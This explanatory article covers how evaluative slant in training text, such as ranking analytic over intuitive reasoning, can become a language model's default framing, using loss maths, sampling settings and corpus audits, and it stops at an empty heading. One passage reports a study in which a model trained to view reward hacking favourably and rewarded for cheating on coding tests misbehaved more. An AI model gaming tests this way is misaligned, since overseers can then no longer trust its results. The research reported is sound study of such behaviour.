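# How evaluative slant in training text can shape the way language models frame ideas

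## Evaluative slant, training text and default framing

Evaluative slant is a consistent tendency in a body of text to present one idea, group or method as better than another, beyond what the stated facts establish. Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on huge collections of text, much of it from the web. If the writers of that text keep ranking one thing above another, a model may do the same in answers to people who never asked for a ranking. Researchers have tested this directly for politics, state media and descriptions of AI by changing the training text and observing the effect on the model. For rankings of ways of reasoning, such as intuition against analysis, most of the evidence comes from observing what finished models produce, which doesn't establish the cause.

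Two short passages, invented for illustration, show what slant looks like.

> Passage A: Intuitive reasoning gives an answer quickly and uses little working memory. Analytic reasoning usually takes longer, uses a lot of working memory and lets a person think through hypothetical cases.

> Passage B: Intuitive reasoning gives an answer quickly and makes little demand on working memory. Analytic reasoning, which is more advanced, usually takes longer, draws heavily on working memory and allows a person to think through hypothetical cases.

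The two passages have the same factual content, which follows Evans and Stanovich's *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013). The paper defends the view that human thinking involves two kinds of process. It defines the reflective kind by its support for hypothetical thinking and its need for working memory, the limited store in which people hold information while they use it. It treats speed as a typical feature, not a defining one. Passage B adds an explicit evaluation, "more advanced". This could be shorthand for something a reader could check, such as "appeared later in evolution" or "makes fewer mistakes on logic problems", but the writer specifies neither these nor any other meaning, so the reader gets a ranking without a reason for it.

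Description and evaluation are hard to separate in this field. Evans and Stanovich print a table of features that psychologists commonly attach to the two kinds of thinking. It lists "biased responses" and "normative responses" alongside "fast" and "slow", where normative means correct by an accepted standard such as logic. They say that perhaps the most persistent fallacy about such theories is that intuition causes all bad thinking and reflection reliably produces right answers. Some theorists built this ranking into their terms. Seymour Epstein, for example, contrasted an "experiential" system with a "rational" one. Anyone who uses those labels passes on the ranking, even in an otherwise neutral sentence.

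### How wording implies rank

A writer can also evaluate without using an evaluative term. The guidelines for labelling evaluative language in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) contrast "She was terrified", which names the emotion, with "She froze and couldn't speak", which leaves the reader to infer it. The same sentence may do both. In Passage A, adding "merely" before "gives an answer quickly" would make intuition seem less valuable without claiming that analysis is better.

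Patel and Pavlick (2021), in *Was it "said" or was it "claimed"?*, list classes of these cues, words that colour a statement without changing its main information. "Claimed", unlike "said", casts doubt on what follows, while "point out" presupposes that what follows is true. The paper uses 11,735 pairs of sentences from Wikipedia. Each pair contains a sentence that editors had judged slanted and the corrected version, which differs by one to five words. For example, a pair might contain "psychologists claim that analysis is more reliable" and "psychologists say that analysis is more reliable".

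Comparisons imply rank through grammar alone. "Girls are just as good as boys at math" and "boys are just as good as girls at math" are logically equivalent, but in each sentence the group named second serves as the standard. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, gave 597 American adults a short news report on research that had found equal scores. Half read a version with boys as the standard, and half read one with girls as the standard. All participants chose which gender was naturally more skilled, then marked the part of the report that had influenced them most. Among the 29% who did not mark any equality statement, 77% chose boys when boys were the standard and 35% did when girls were. Among the rest, the figures were 51% and 29%.

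Four experiments by Holmes, Doherty and Flusberg (2022) had already found that weaker effect in people who mark the equality statements. In the newer experiments, readers who did better on a separate test of drawing such inferences were more likely to pick the group used as the standard, so the effect seems to depend on understanding the implication. Many of those who marked the statements apparently understood it too but rejected it because it matched a stereotype, which would explain the weaker effect. When Holmes and colleagues replaced the genders with children from Montana and Wyoming, groups with no clear stereotype about mathematical ability, marking the statements made no significant difference. Overall, 65% chose Montana when it was the standard and 43% when it was not. The authors acknowledge that their evidence for deliberate rejection is indirect.

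The same pattern holds for status more broadly. In *Comparison focus in intergroup comparisons*, Bruckmüller and Abele (2010) ran three experiments with texts that compared two groups. The texts treated one group as the norm and the other as the case to be explained. Readers saw the norm group as more powerful and higher in status, even when both groups were fictitious, but they also saw it as less communal.

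These experiments all concern groups of people, and applying them to ways of reasoning is an inference, though a natural one. A writer who defends intuition by saying "intuition can be just as good as analysis" makes analysis the standard. An article on why some people fail to think analytically also treats analysis as the norm if no companion article asks why others fail to trust their intuitions. In a 2018 study described by Holmes and colleagues, Chestnut and Markman found that people who were asked outright rated the "as good as" sentences as fairly egalitarian, even though the same wording shifted their judgements of ability. A corpus search for phrases like "more advanced" would miss this kind of slant, and a human reader might too.

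### The stages of training

A language model is trained in several stages, and slant can enter at any of them. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge corpus. Many developers end pretraining with midtraining, which uses a smaller, selected set of text. The result is a base model, which can continue a passage but has not been trained as an assistant. During training, developers save copies of the model called checkpoints, and a researcher who has several of them can look for when a preference appeared.

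Post-training is all the later training that turns the pretrained model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference optimisation follows, in which the model trains on pairs of answers, one marked better, and learns to favour the kind marked better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one without a separate scoring model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older method, first trains a scoring model on people's choices.

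The people who write the example answers or mark the pairs have preferences of their own. De Neys and Raoelison (2025), in *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition*, asked people to rate imaginary reasoners who either followed their intuition or reflected at length. Participants preferred the reflective reasoner even when both were described as scoring 95% on a test. In another study, participants could bet on one of the reasoners for a £1 bonus, and 76.8% bet on the accurate deliberator against 21.6% on the equally accurate intuitive reasoner. If annotators bring that preference to their work, post-training could teach it to a model whose pretraining text contained no such slant, though the studies did not involve annotators.

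A model's preference need not match the proportions in its training text. Amplification means that the preference is more lopsided than the text, as when 60% of the comparisons in a corpus favour analysis but 90% of the model's answers do. Persistence means that a default survives training or instructions meant to change it.

### What counts as a default

Default framing is the evaluation or angle that appears in a model's answer when the prompt doesn't ask for one. For example, if a model is asked many times to explain the difference between intuitive and analytic reasoning, and it regularly describes analysis as more advanced, it has a default. A single such answer would be weak evidence, since models usually produce different text on each run.

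Some angle is unavoidable. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychology of Framing*, point out that anyone who communicates has to choose what to say, what to leave out and how to say it. A default is therefore no fault in itself, and Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, starts from a similarly value-free idea of bias. He treats a model as a function that takes an input *a* and produces an output *o*, and defines bias as

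B = 1 / D( P(o | a) ‖ P(o) )

P(o) is the probability distribution over outputs when the input is ignored, P(o | a) is the distribution given the input, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. If the input makes no difference, the two distributions are identical, D is zero and the bias B is infinite. A default framing is part of P(o), while B measures how closely the model's output distribution stays to P(o) when a prompt warrants a departure from it. The formula does not determine whether a bias is harmful. Resnik argues that this also requires a norm about which information a system may properly use.

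Researchers can easily mistake a framing effect, which is a change in a model's answer caused by the wording of the prompt, for the model's default framing. Patel and Pavlick measured a framing effect when they gave both versions of their Wikipedia sentences to early models of the GPT-2 family and let the models continue the text. After the slanted versions, the continuations contained more positive words (5.0% against 4.0%) and more negative ones (4.9% against 3.8%). The comparison shows that the models responded to small cues, but not what they would have written about the same subject unprompted. To find a default, a researcher needs neutral prompts, preferably many, because a prompt that seems neutral may still contain an "as good as" comparison.

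Evaluative slant is different from factual error. Evidence can show that "analytic reasoning always gives the right answer" is false, but "analytic reasoning is more advanced" can't be checked until someone defines "advanced". Traditional accounts describe analytic answers as slow, but *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* cites experiments in which most people who gave the analytic answer after a chance to reconsider had already given it as their quick first response. If a model repeats the older account, its output is partly wrong but may still rank neither kind of thinking above the other.

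A model may also agree with whatever the user says. If someone writes "I've always found analytic people more mature" and the model agrees, that is weak evidence of its default framing, especially if it would also agree with a user who held the opposite opinion.

### Four explanations of an observed default

Suppose a model calls analysis more advanced in most of its answers to neutral prompts. Four explanations are possible, and more than one may be true of the same model.

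The ranking may come from the pretraining text. Resnik argues for this kind of explanation in general, using three statements about nurses: they are healthcare workers, they are likely to wear blue at work, and they are likely to wear a dress on formal occasions. All three are statistically true in present-day America, but only the first is part of what "nurse" means. The other two happen to be true now, and it would be improper to guess from the third that a woman at a party is a nurse. Pretraining rewards a model for matching the statistics of text, which do not separate what a word means from what happens to be true. By the same reasoning, a model would absorb "analysis needs working memory" and "analysis is more advanced" in the same way. However, Resnik's paper is an argument and reports no experiment that altered the training text.

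Post-training may instead have produced the ranking, or strengthened a weak one. De Neys and Raoelison found that ChatGPT 3.5 and 4 share the human preference for deliberation, and suggest that the models probably picked it up from the language in their training data. Both models had been through post-training, and the study included no base model for comparison, so the preference could have come from either that data or post-training.

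A third possibility is that the judgement is justified. Analysis may be better for the kind of problem the model is addressing, in which case slanted text isn't needed to explain the default. According to Evans and Stanovich, intuition does reasonably well in an environment that offers useful, well-practised cues, and badly where such cues are missing or where other people, such as advertisers, arrange them for their own profit. *Beyond the Surface*, a paper on theories of decision-making, cites evidence that the quality of a decision depends on the fit between the thinking style and the task, and that rapid intuitive judgements are sometimes more accurate. So there are good grounds for a model to recommend analysis for an unfamiliar contract whose wording the other side chose. The evidence gives much less support to the general claim that analysis is the higher form of thought. The preference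 that De Neys and Raoelison found in people also goes beyond what accuracy can justify, since it remained when the stated scores were equal.

Finally, the default may be an artefact of measurement. A researcher who asks a model which kind of reasoning is more advanced will get a ranking because the question requires one. Holmes and colleagues faced this problem with human participants, who had to choose either girls or boys, so they added a confidence rating to let reluctant participants express doubt. Scoring can also distort the results. Many researchers use an LLM judge, a language model that classifies or scores other models' answers, and a judge with the same lean as the model under test could classify a slanted answer as neutral.

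The choice between direct and indirect questions also matters. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) explains that in research on language models, an "explicit" attitude usually means one obtained by asking directly, and an "implicit" attitude one obtained indirectly. The terms do not refer to controlled and automatic thought, as they do in psychology. The two methods can give opposite results. Hofmann and colleagues (2024), whose work Resnik cites, found models that described African Americans favourably but still showed prejudice against their dialect. When results conflict in this way, one of the methods may be faulty, or the model may have different defaults in different settings. A researcher has to find out which before looking for a cause in the training text.

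## How a language model turns repeated evaluations into a default

During pretraining, a model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Training then adjusts the model to make the actual next token more probable. If writers often follow "analytic reasoning is" with "more advanced", those tokens become more probable after that phrase, and with enough repetition they can become the model's usual answer.

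### Why the loss is lowest when the model matches the corpus

The loss is a number that measures how badly the model predicts, and training reduces it step by step. The usual loss for next-token prediction is cross-entropy:

L = average over the corpus of −log p(next token | preceding text)

The lower the probability the model gave a token, the more that token adds to the loss, from nothing at probability 1 to a lot near zero.

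Suppose the words "the more advanced kind of reasoning is" occur 1,000 times in a corpus, 700 times before "analytic" and 300 times before "intuitive". If the model gives "analytic" probability p and "intuitive" 1 − p, its average loss at that point is

−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.7/p = 0.3/(1 − p), so the loss is lowest at p = 0.7. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.61 at that point, 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.76 at p = 0.9. At p = 1 it is infinite, because the model would give probability zero to 300 continuations that occur.

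The same holds for any number of possible tokens. As *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains, the cross-entropy loss equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data and the model's probabilities, plus a constant that the model can't change. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, writes the ideal solution as a ratio of counts:

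p(token | context) = count(context followed by token) / count(context)

This ratio does not depend on whether the sentences counted are true. An article that disputes the ranking affects the result only by adding more text to the count.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text when some of that text is wrong. He trained small models from scratch on maths problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. When all the incorrect solutions followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution received between 43.5% and 48.8% of the probability, depending on the size of the model. Exact matching would give 50%, and much of the shortfall was because the false solutions were slightly shorter. When the false rule supplied 60%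 of the solutions, the model gave the false solution the higher probability in 72% of pairs. When it supplied 80%, the model did so in 90% of pairs. These last two figures count pairs and don't measure how much more probable the false solution was.

Errors without a consistent pattern did worse. Against them, an 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 59% of the probability, though it had no such advantage in smaller models. By analogy, a ranking that thousands of writers express in the same way should keep its full share of the probability, while scattered and contradictory opinions might lose some of theirs. The analogy is loose, since Krestnikov studied sums and altered Wikipedia paragraphs, and one consistent false rule of a different design did somewhat worse than the truth. Still, conflicting facts gave a similar result. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2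 XL (trained the existing model further) on pairs of contradictory facts, and the model then gave the two versions average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41.

### A mixture of sources

A corpus has many authors, and they disagree. To predict how a passage continues, it helps to know what kind of author wrote it, so a model's answer can be described as a mixture over kinds of source:

p(answer | prompt) = Σₛ p(s | prompt) × p(answer | s)

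Here, s is a kind of source, such as textbooks or personal essays. p(s | prompt) is the probability that a text beginning like the prompt comes from that kind of source, and p(answer | s) is how often such sources give that answer. The formula assumes that once the source is known, the rest of the prompt doesn't affect the evaluation.

Language models can learn to tell sources apart without being given a list of them. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, invented an encyclopedia with three equally common types of author. A-type authors believed one set of statements, B-type authors believed another, and O-type authors believed both, even where they contradicted each other. He trained a small network on 10,000 short articles without author labels. The network roughly reproduced the mixture: 31% of the articles it generated fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author and 36%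 only an O-type author. A simple classifier could identify the author type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for A-type articles, 89% of the output was A-type.

Real text gives similar results, including for evaluations. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. A single unit came to track whether a review was favourable, with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network generate positive or negative reviews. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that models also group sources that share beliefs and a writing style, such as the New York Times and the BBC, and write to match whichever group the prompt suggests.

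An invented example shows how the mixture produces a default. Suppose 60% of the comparisons between analysis and intuition come from textbooks, which favour analysis 90% of the time. The other 40% come from personal essays, which favour it 40% of the time. If the prompt gives no clue about the source, the model favours analysis with probability

(0.6 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.70

Neither kind of source favours analysis 70% of the time. The default belongs to the blend.

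Now suppose the prompt begins with a sentence that favours intuition. Textbooks would contain such a sentence in 10% of cases and essays in 60%. By Bayes' rule, the weights become proportional to 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for textbooks and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for essays, or 20% and 80%. The model then favours analysis with probability

(0.2 × 0.9) + (0.8 × 0.4) = 0.50

This is a framing effect: one sentence has removed the lean, although the model has learned nothing new about either kind of source.

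The model's own words also shift the weights. If its answer to the unmarked prompt opens with a sentence favouring analysis, the weight on textbooks rises from 60% to 77%, and the next comparison favours analysis with probability 0.79. A long answer may therefore be more one-sided than a short one.

The formula treats "an answer that favours analysis" as a single outcome, although a model can express it in many ways and the loss applies only to tokens. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give some evidence that this is reasonable. They sampled 50 answers to each of many factual and mathematical questions and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. For base models that answered without reasoning first, the share of answers in the largest group was a good guide to accuracy. When about 70% of the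 answers agreed, for example, the shared answer was right about 70% of the time. They argue that a model that is too confident in one meaning could lower its loss by making all phrasings of that meaning less probable, and that training is likely to find such easy improvements. This evidence is limited because their questions had correct answers, and because a model can be right at the expected rate across many questions without matching the corpus on each one.

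### How output settings sharpen a majority

What users see also depends on how the software chooses tokens from the model's probabilities. The main setting is temperature, t. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives the formula, which raises each probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

pₜ(x) = p(x)^(1/t) / Σ p(x′)^(1/t)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, each probability is squared before rescaling, so 70% and 30% become 0.49 and 0.09, and the first option's share rises to 0.49 / 0.58, or about 84%. As the temperature approaches zero, the distribution concentrates on the most likely option, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Greedy decoding always selects that option, so its share rises from 70% to 100%.

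| Model's probability of favouring analysis | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.2 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 73% | 100% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | over 99.9% | 100% |

So amplification can occur even when the model's probabilities match the corpus exactly. Post-training may also cause it by changing the probabilities. A researcher who uses greedy decoding can't tell a 55% lean from a 90% one without looking at the probabilities.

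The table's figures apply when a single token determines which view the model expresses, but in practice the majority view may have several wordings. If the 70% is split among four openings at 17.5% each, while the 30% has only one, greedy decoding picks the minority view. At a temperature of 0.5, the model then expresses the majority view only 58% of the time instead of 84%. Krestnikov warns of the same effect in his experiments, where the model could favor the correct solution merely because the errors took many forms.

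Raising the temperature doesn't always restore the lost variety. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), researchers asked the model Phi-3 to answer survey questions as members of different social groups, and its answers stayed too uniform even at high temperatures. If the probabilities are already very lopsided, a moderate change in temperature has little effect.

### Statements that affect unrelated prompts

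So far the model has only repeated comparisons when a prompt called for one. But a model trained on the claim that analysis is more advanced might also apply that claim to prompts that don't contain it, for instance by telling a user to ignore a bad feeling about a job offer and list the pros and cons. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "out-of-context learning" for effects of this kind. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) defines it as absorbing declarative statements from training and applying them in different contexts.

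In the classic test, a researcher trains a model on descriptions of fictional chatbots, such as "Pangolin speaks in German", an example from *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), and then prompts it as Pangolin to see whether it answers in German. In *Taken out of context* (2023), which introduced these tests, models failed after ordinary fine-tuning but succeeded once the researchers added paraphrases of the descriptions, and larger models did better. If the same applies to evaluations, a ranking that recurs on the web in many wordings is more likely to affect a model's answers than one copied word for word.

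Models can also match behaviour to a description they learned in training. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on the names and described habits of invented chatbots, without any sample dialogue. When shown typical responses, the model could name at least one of the chatbots that would have produced them.

The source of a statement also affects how much a model learns from it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave famous people random aliases and trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on definitions of those aliases, each marked with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with one tag agreed with question-and-answer pairs elsewhere in the training data, and definitions with the other tag contradicted them. The researchers then trained the model on new definitions that had the same tags but no accompanying questions. The model made more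 use of the new definitions with the reliable tag, although nothing else marked them as more trustworthy. The difference was small but consistent across 20 runs. An evaluation that appears in encyclopedias might therefore influence a model more than the same evaluation appearing equally often on a forum.

These experiments show that statements can change a model's behaviour without appearing in the prompt. However, they used fine-tuning and facts about named individuals or characters. Tice and colleagues found a comparable effect when they trained models from scratch with extra text about AI. None of these studies tested a ranking of ways of reasoning.

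### Persona vectors in pretraining

Another question is how early a model might form attitudes from text. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of four character traits inside a model: evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), impoliteness and humour. A persona vector is a direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, that corresponds to such a trait.

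The researchers worked mainly with OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released checkpoints from throughout pretraining. Since a base model isn't trained to follow instructions, they described a character called Alex as having either a trait or its opposite, then let the model continue a passage such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet". An LLM judge scored each continuation for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discarded those that fell short on either. They then averaged the activations for each version of Alex and subtracted one average from the other to get the persona vector.

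To test a vector, the researchers added a multiple of it to the model's activations while the model continued neutral prompts, and checked whether the corresponding trait became stronger. This worked from about 0.22% of the way through pretraining. The true onset may be earlier, because the method needs a checkpoint that can already write coherent text. The effect for evil levelled off after about 12 billion tokens, while the effect for humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

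Vectors from early checkpoints also worked on the finished assistant, after supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and a further stage of reinforcement learning. Post-training changed how strongly the vectors affected the output, with most of the weakening at the DPO stage, but they still had an effect. Their directions shifted during pretraining, and the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 means an identical direction. A second model, Apertus-8B, gave broadly similar results, except that most of its earlier evil vectors had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

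The experiment makes it plausible that an evaluative stance such as "analysis is superior" could form early and survive post-training, but the researchers didn't test any such stance. A ranking of two ideas may not correspond to a single direction as rudeness does. The researchers also didn't vary the training text, so the experiment doesn't show which text produced the vectors. Even if a model represents the view that analysis is superior, it may rarely express that view by default. Without the added vector, the OLMo-3 base model scored only about 1.5 out of 100 for evil on neutral prompts, even though it contained a direction for evil.

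### Where the mixture account breaks down

The 70% in the example depends on the model matching its corpus perfectly. Izzo tested how closely the Pythia models, whose training text is public, match theirs by comparing their next-token probabilities with counts from the corpus. For 20% of his test passages, the largest model matched the counts almost exactly. Many of the best matches were boilerplate, such as standard snippets of code, with only one likely continuation. The match was much worse for common passages with many different continuations, even when the corpus contained more than 10,000 examples. This is a concern for evaluations because contested comparisons also have mixed continuations. The match was better for longer passages, and where it was poor, the model tended to spread its probability too widely. If evaluations follow the same pattern, a poor match would more often weaken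 a default than exaggerate it.

A more basic gap is that most prompts appear nowhere in the corpus, so the model has no counts to match and has to generalise. The mixture formula doesn't determine how far it will generalise. For example, a corpus that ranks analysis above intuition might or might not lead a model to rank engineers above artists.

Predictions about how training will change a model can be wrong when they rest on common associations. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a model to name favourite sports teams from the American South and another to name teams from coastal states, with fewer than 100 examples each. He expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Both changed their answers to political questions, but in similar ways and with no clear partisan direction.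 On a scale from 0 to 9, the original model rated its support for gay marriage at 9 almost every time, while both copies sometimes answered 1. Terry suggests that the copies may simply have learned to express opinions, or become less coherent.

Other results are mixed. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), a paper on forecasting such effects, cites one study where training on beneficial values made models more sycophantic and another where training on specific good traits improved behaviour broadly. In the experiments by Tice and colleagues, the benefit of adding positive text about AI extended to questions the text didn't cover, but the harm from negative text didn't extend beyond the questions it covered.

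A model's statements about a subject may also be a poor guide to what it has learned. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in a test) as acceptable and useful. Afterwards the model described reward hacking favorably, even when challenged. The researchers then rewarded it for cheating on coding problems. Models that learn to cheat this way often start to misbehave in other settings, and the documents were meant to prevent this. Instead, the model misbehaved more than a model that had not been trained on the documents.

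A different set of documents claimed that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences, a link that the model didn't already make. This time, the model reasoned about ethical questions in that way more often after it learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one, although they tested only one model and one set of coding problems. A model might similarly learn to call intuition and analysis equals when asked, but still steer people towards analysis when giving advice.

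## Measuring slant in the training text

The earlier examples assumed that 70% of the comparisons in a corpus favour analysis. To find the real figure, a researcher has to count them, which requires a corpus that anyone can download. Most of these are too big to analyse whole. Dolma 3, the pretraining corpus of the open model OLMo 3, takes up about four terabytes. The researcher therefore draws a random sample and picks out the passages that compare analysis with intuition. A coder, either a person or a language model, marks each passage as favouring analysis, intuition or neither. People also code some of the passages to find out how often the coder is wrong. The result is a ratio, such as three passages for analysis to every one for intuition, with an interval that reflects the uncertainty.

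### Political content in six training sets

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) does this kind of audit for politics. The figures here come from the paper's 2026 revision, which covers three open models: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. The researchers chose models whose pretraining corpora don't overlap so that they wouldn't count a lean in the same text three times. For OLMo 3, they also had the midtraining, SFT and DPO data.

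They used reservoir sampling, which gives every document an equal chance of selection in a single pass through the corpus. To sample N documents, the program starts with the first N. It then adds each later document, the kth, with probability N/k, and each one added replaces a random document in the sample. Excluding code, maths and non-English text, the six samples contained about 1.4 million documents.

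Two language models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Both were prompted to consider partisan vocabulary ("estate tax" or "death tax"), political positions and what the text left out. If one label was neutral and the other was left or right, the document received the left or right label. If one was left and the other was right, it received Gemma's label.

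| Training set | Stage | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (OLMo 3) | Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 (1.73–1.82) |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | Pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 (2.17–2.38) |
| The Pile (Pythia) | Pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 (2.45–2.66) |
| Dolmino 3 (OLMo 3) | Midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 (1.59–1.73) |
| OLMo 3 SFT data | Post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 (5.75–6.90) |
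| OLMo 3 DPO data | Post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 (4.17–4.80) |

On average, 5.4% of the documents in the first four sets leaned left or right, compared with 2.5% in the two post-training sets. The average ratio is much higher in the post-training sets, at about 5.4, than in the first four, at about 2.1. Across all six sets, it is about 3.2.

The researchers calculated the intervals with a bootstrap, resampling each sample 10,000 times with replacement and recalculating the ratio each time. The intervals account for chance in which documents were sampled, but not for the classifier's mistakes. On 2,923 American news articles that people had labelled, the classifier correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning articles and 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true ratios may be higher. It did better on 145 documents from Dolma, where it identified 89% of the right-leaning documents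 and 81% of the left-leaning ones.

Mislabeled neutral text could matter more, because there is so much neutral text. The classifier gave a political label to 14% of the neutral news articles. Its error rate on neutral documents must be lower in the pretraining sets, where it gave such a label to only 5.4% of all documents. But even a 1% error rate would account for more than a sixth of the documents it labeled political.

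As a check, Ceron and colleagues counted documents from 94 popular American news outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of the matched documents in the three sets that record web addresses. This is weaker support than it seems because the check used only documents the classifier had already marked as left or right, and 79% of the outlets on the list were left-leaning.

### Why a match between text and model is only a correlation

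Ceron and colleagues also compared the text with the models' own opinions on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. They scored each training set on each issue as

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of documents that support the policy and O the number that oppose it. In RefinedWeb, for example, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives 0.59. The models' scores came from their answers to 239 statements from European voting-advice applications. The average correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. For the OLMo 3 base model and Dolma 3 it was 0.92. Only Pythia and the Pile had no significant correlation, at 0.66.

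The authors describe these correlations as "associative rather than causal". Each is based on only eight issues and shows whether corpus and model scores rise and fall together, not whether they are equally strong. If a corpus scored 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on three issues and a model scored 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the correlation would be a perfect 1, even though the model would be far more lopsided. A high correlation therefore can't show whether the model amplified the corpus's slant.

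A more serious problem is that the corpora resemble one another. The stances of the three pretraining sets and the midtraining set correlate at 0.96 on average, so Falcon 2 would probably match the Pile almost as well as its own corpus. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, an earlier study by Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), found a similar match. It used keywords such as "lethal injection" to find documents about 32 US Supreme Court cases in five open corpora. Llama 3 70B scored each document's support for the court's decision, and its scores correlated at 0.68 with human scores on 80 documents. Two versions of OLMo correlated at 0.57 and 0.63 with Dolma, the corpus they had trained on. But GPT-4o, whose training data OpenAI has not disclosed, also correlated significantly with Dolma and two other open corpora.

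The slant in a model's output might also match the slant in its training text because both reflect something else, such as the state of the evidence. To find out whether the text shaped the model, researchers have to change the text and hold everything else fixed.

### An invented audit of analysis and intuition

In an invented example, a researcher collects 1,000 passages from an open corpus that rank analytic and intuitive reasoning. A language model classifies 700 of them as ranking analysis higher and 300 as ranking intuition higher, a ratio of 2.3. The standard error of the 70% share is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) = 0.0145. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of that share, from 67.2% to 72.8%, which corresponds to ratios from 2.0 to 2.7.

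Now suppose that the coder gets 10% of the passages in each group wrong. If θ is the true share that favours analysis, the coder will report a share of

p = 0.9θ + 0.1(1 − θ)

Setting p to 0.7 gives θ = 0.75, so the true ratio is 3.0. Errors of this kind pull the count towards an even split, because the larger group loses more passages than it gains. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the general correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

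θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here, q₁ is the proportion of passages favouring analysis that the coder gets right, and q₀ is the same for passages favouring intuition. The direction of the errors matters a lot:

| Errors behind a count of 700 to 300 | True share favouring analysis | True ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 2.3 |
| 10% of each group | 75% | 3.0 |
| 10% of the passages favouring intuition only | 67% | 2.0 |
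| 10% of the passages favouring analysis only | 78% | 3.5 |

A language model used to code text for slant may make errors that favor one side. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, found that language models labeled political statements differently depending on which party the statement came from. People in the original experiment did this only for extreme parties, but the models also did it for moderate ones. A model that favors analysis, as ChatGPT did in De Neys and Raoelison's study, might likewise label a balanced passage as praise for analysis.

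To estimate the error rates, the researcher has people code 200 more passages that the language model has also coded, which adds uncertainty. With 10% errors in each group, the Rogan–Gladen interval is 75% plus or minus 6.3 percentage points, compared with 2.8 points when the researcher ignored the model's errors. Chen and colleagues prove that another method, prediction-powered inference, is more precise in large samples. It corrects the model's overall share by the average gap between the model and the people on the checked passages. If the model marked 70% of passages as favouring analysis, both overall and in the checked set, and the people marked 75% of the checked set, the estimate is 0.70 + 0.05 = 0.75, plus or minus 5.2 points. The ratio is then 3.0, with an interval from 2.3 to 4.0.

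The checked passages need to resemble the rest. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that the Rogan–Gladen correction becomes inaccurate if the coder's error rates differ between the validation set and the full count. For example, a coder that does well on textbooks may misread sarcasm on a forum. Human annotators also disagree. When two annotators coded 200 documents for Ceron and colleagues, their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.89 for environmental protection to 0.48 for financial policy.

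### Slant without an explicit ranking

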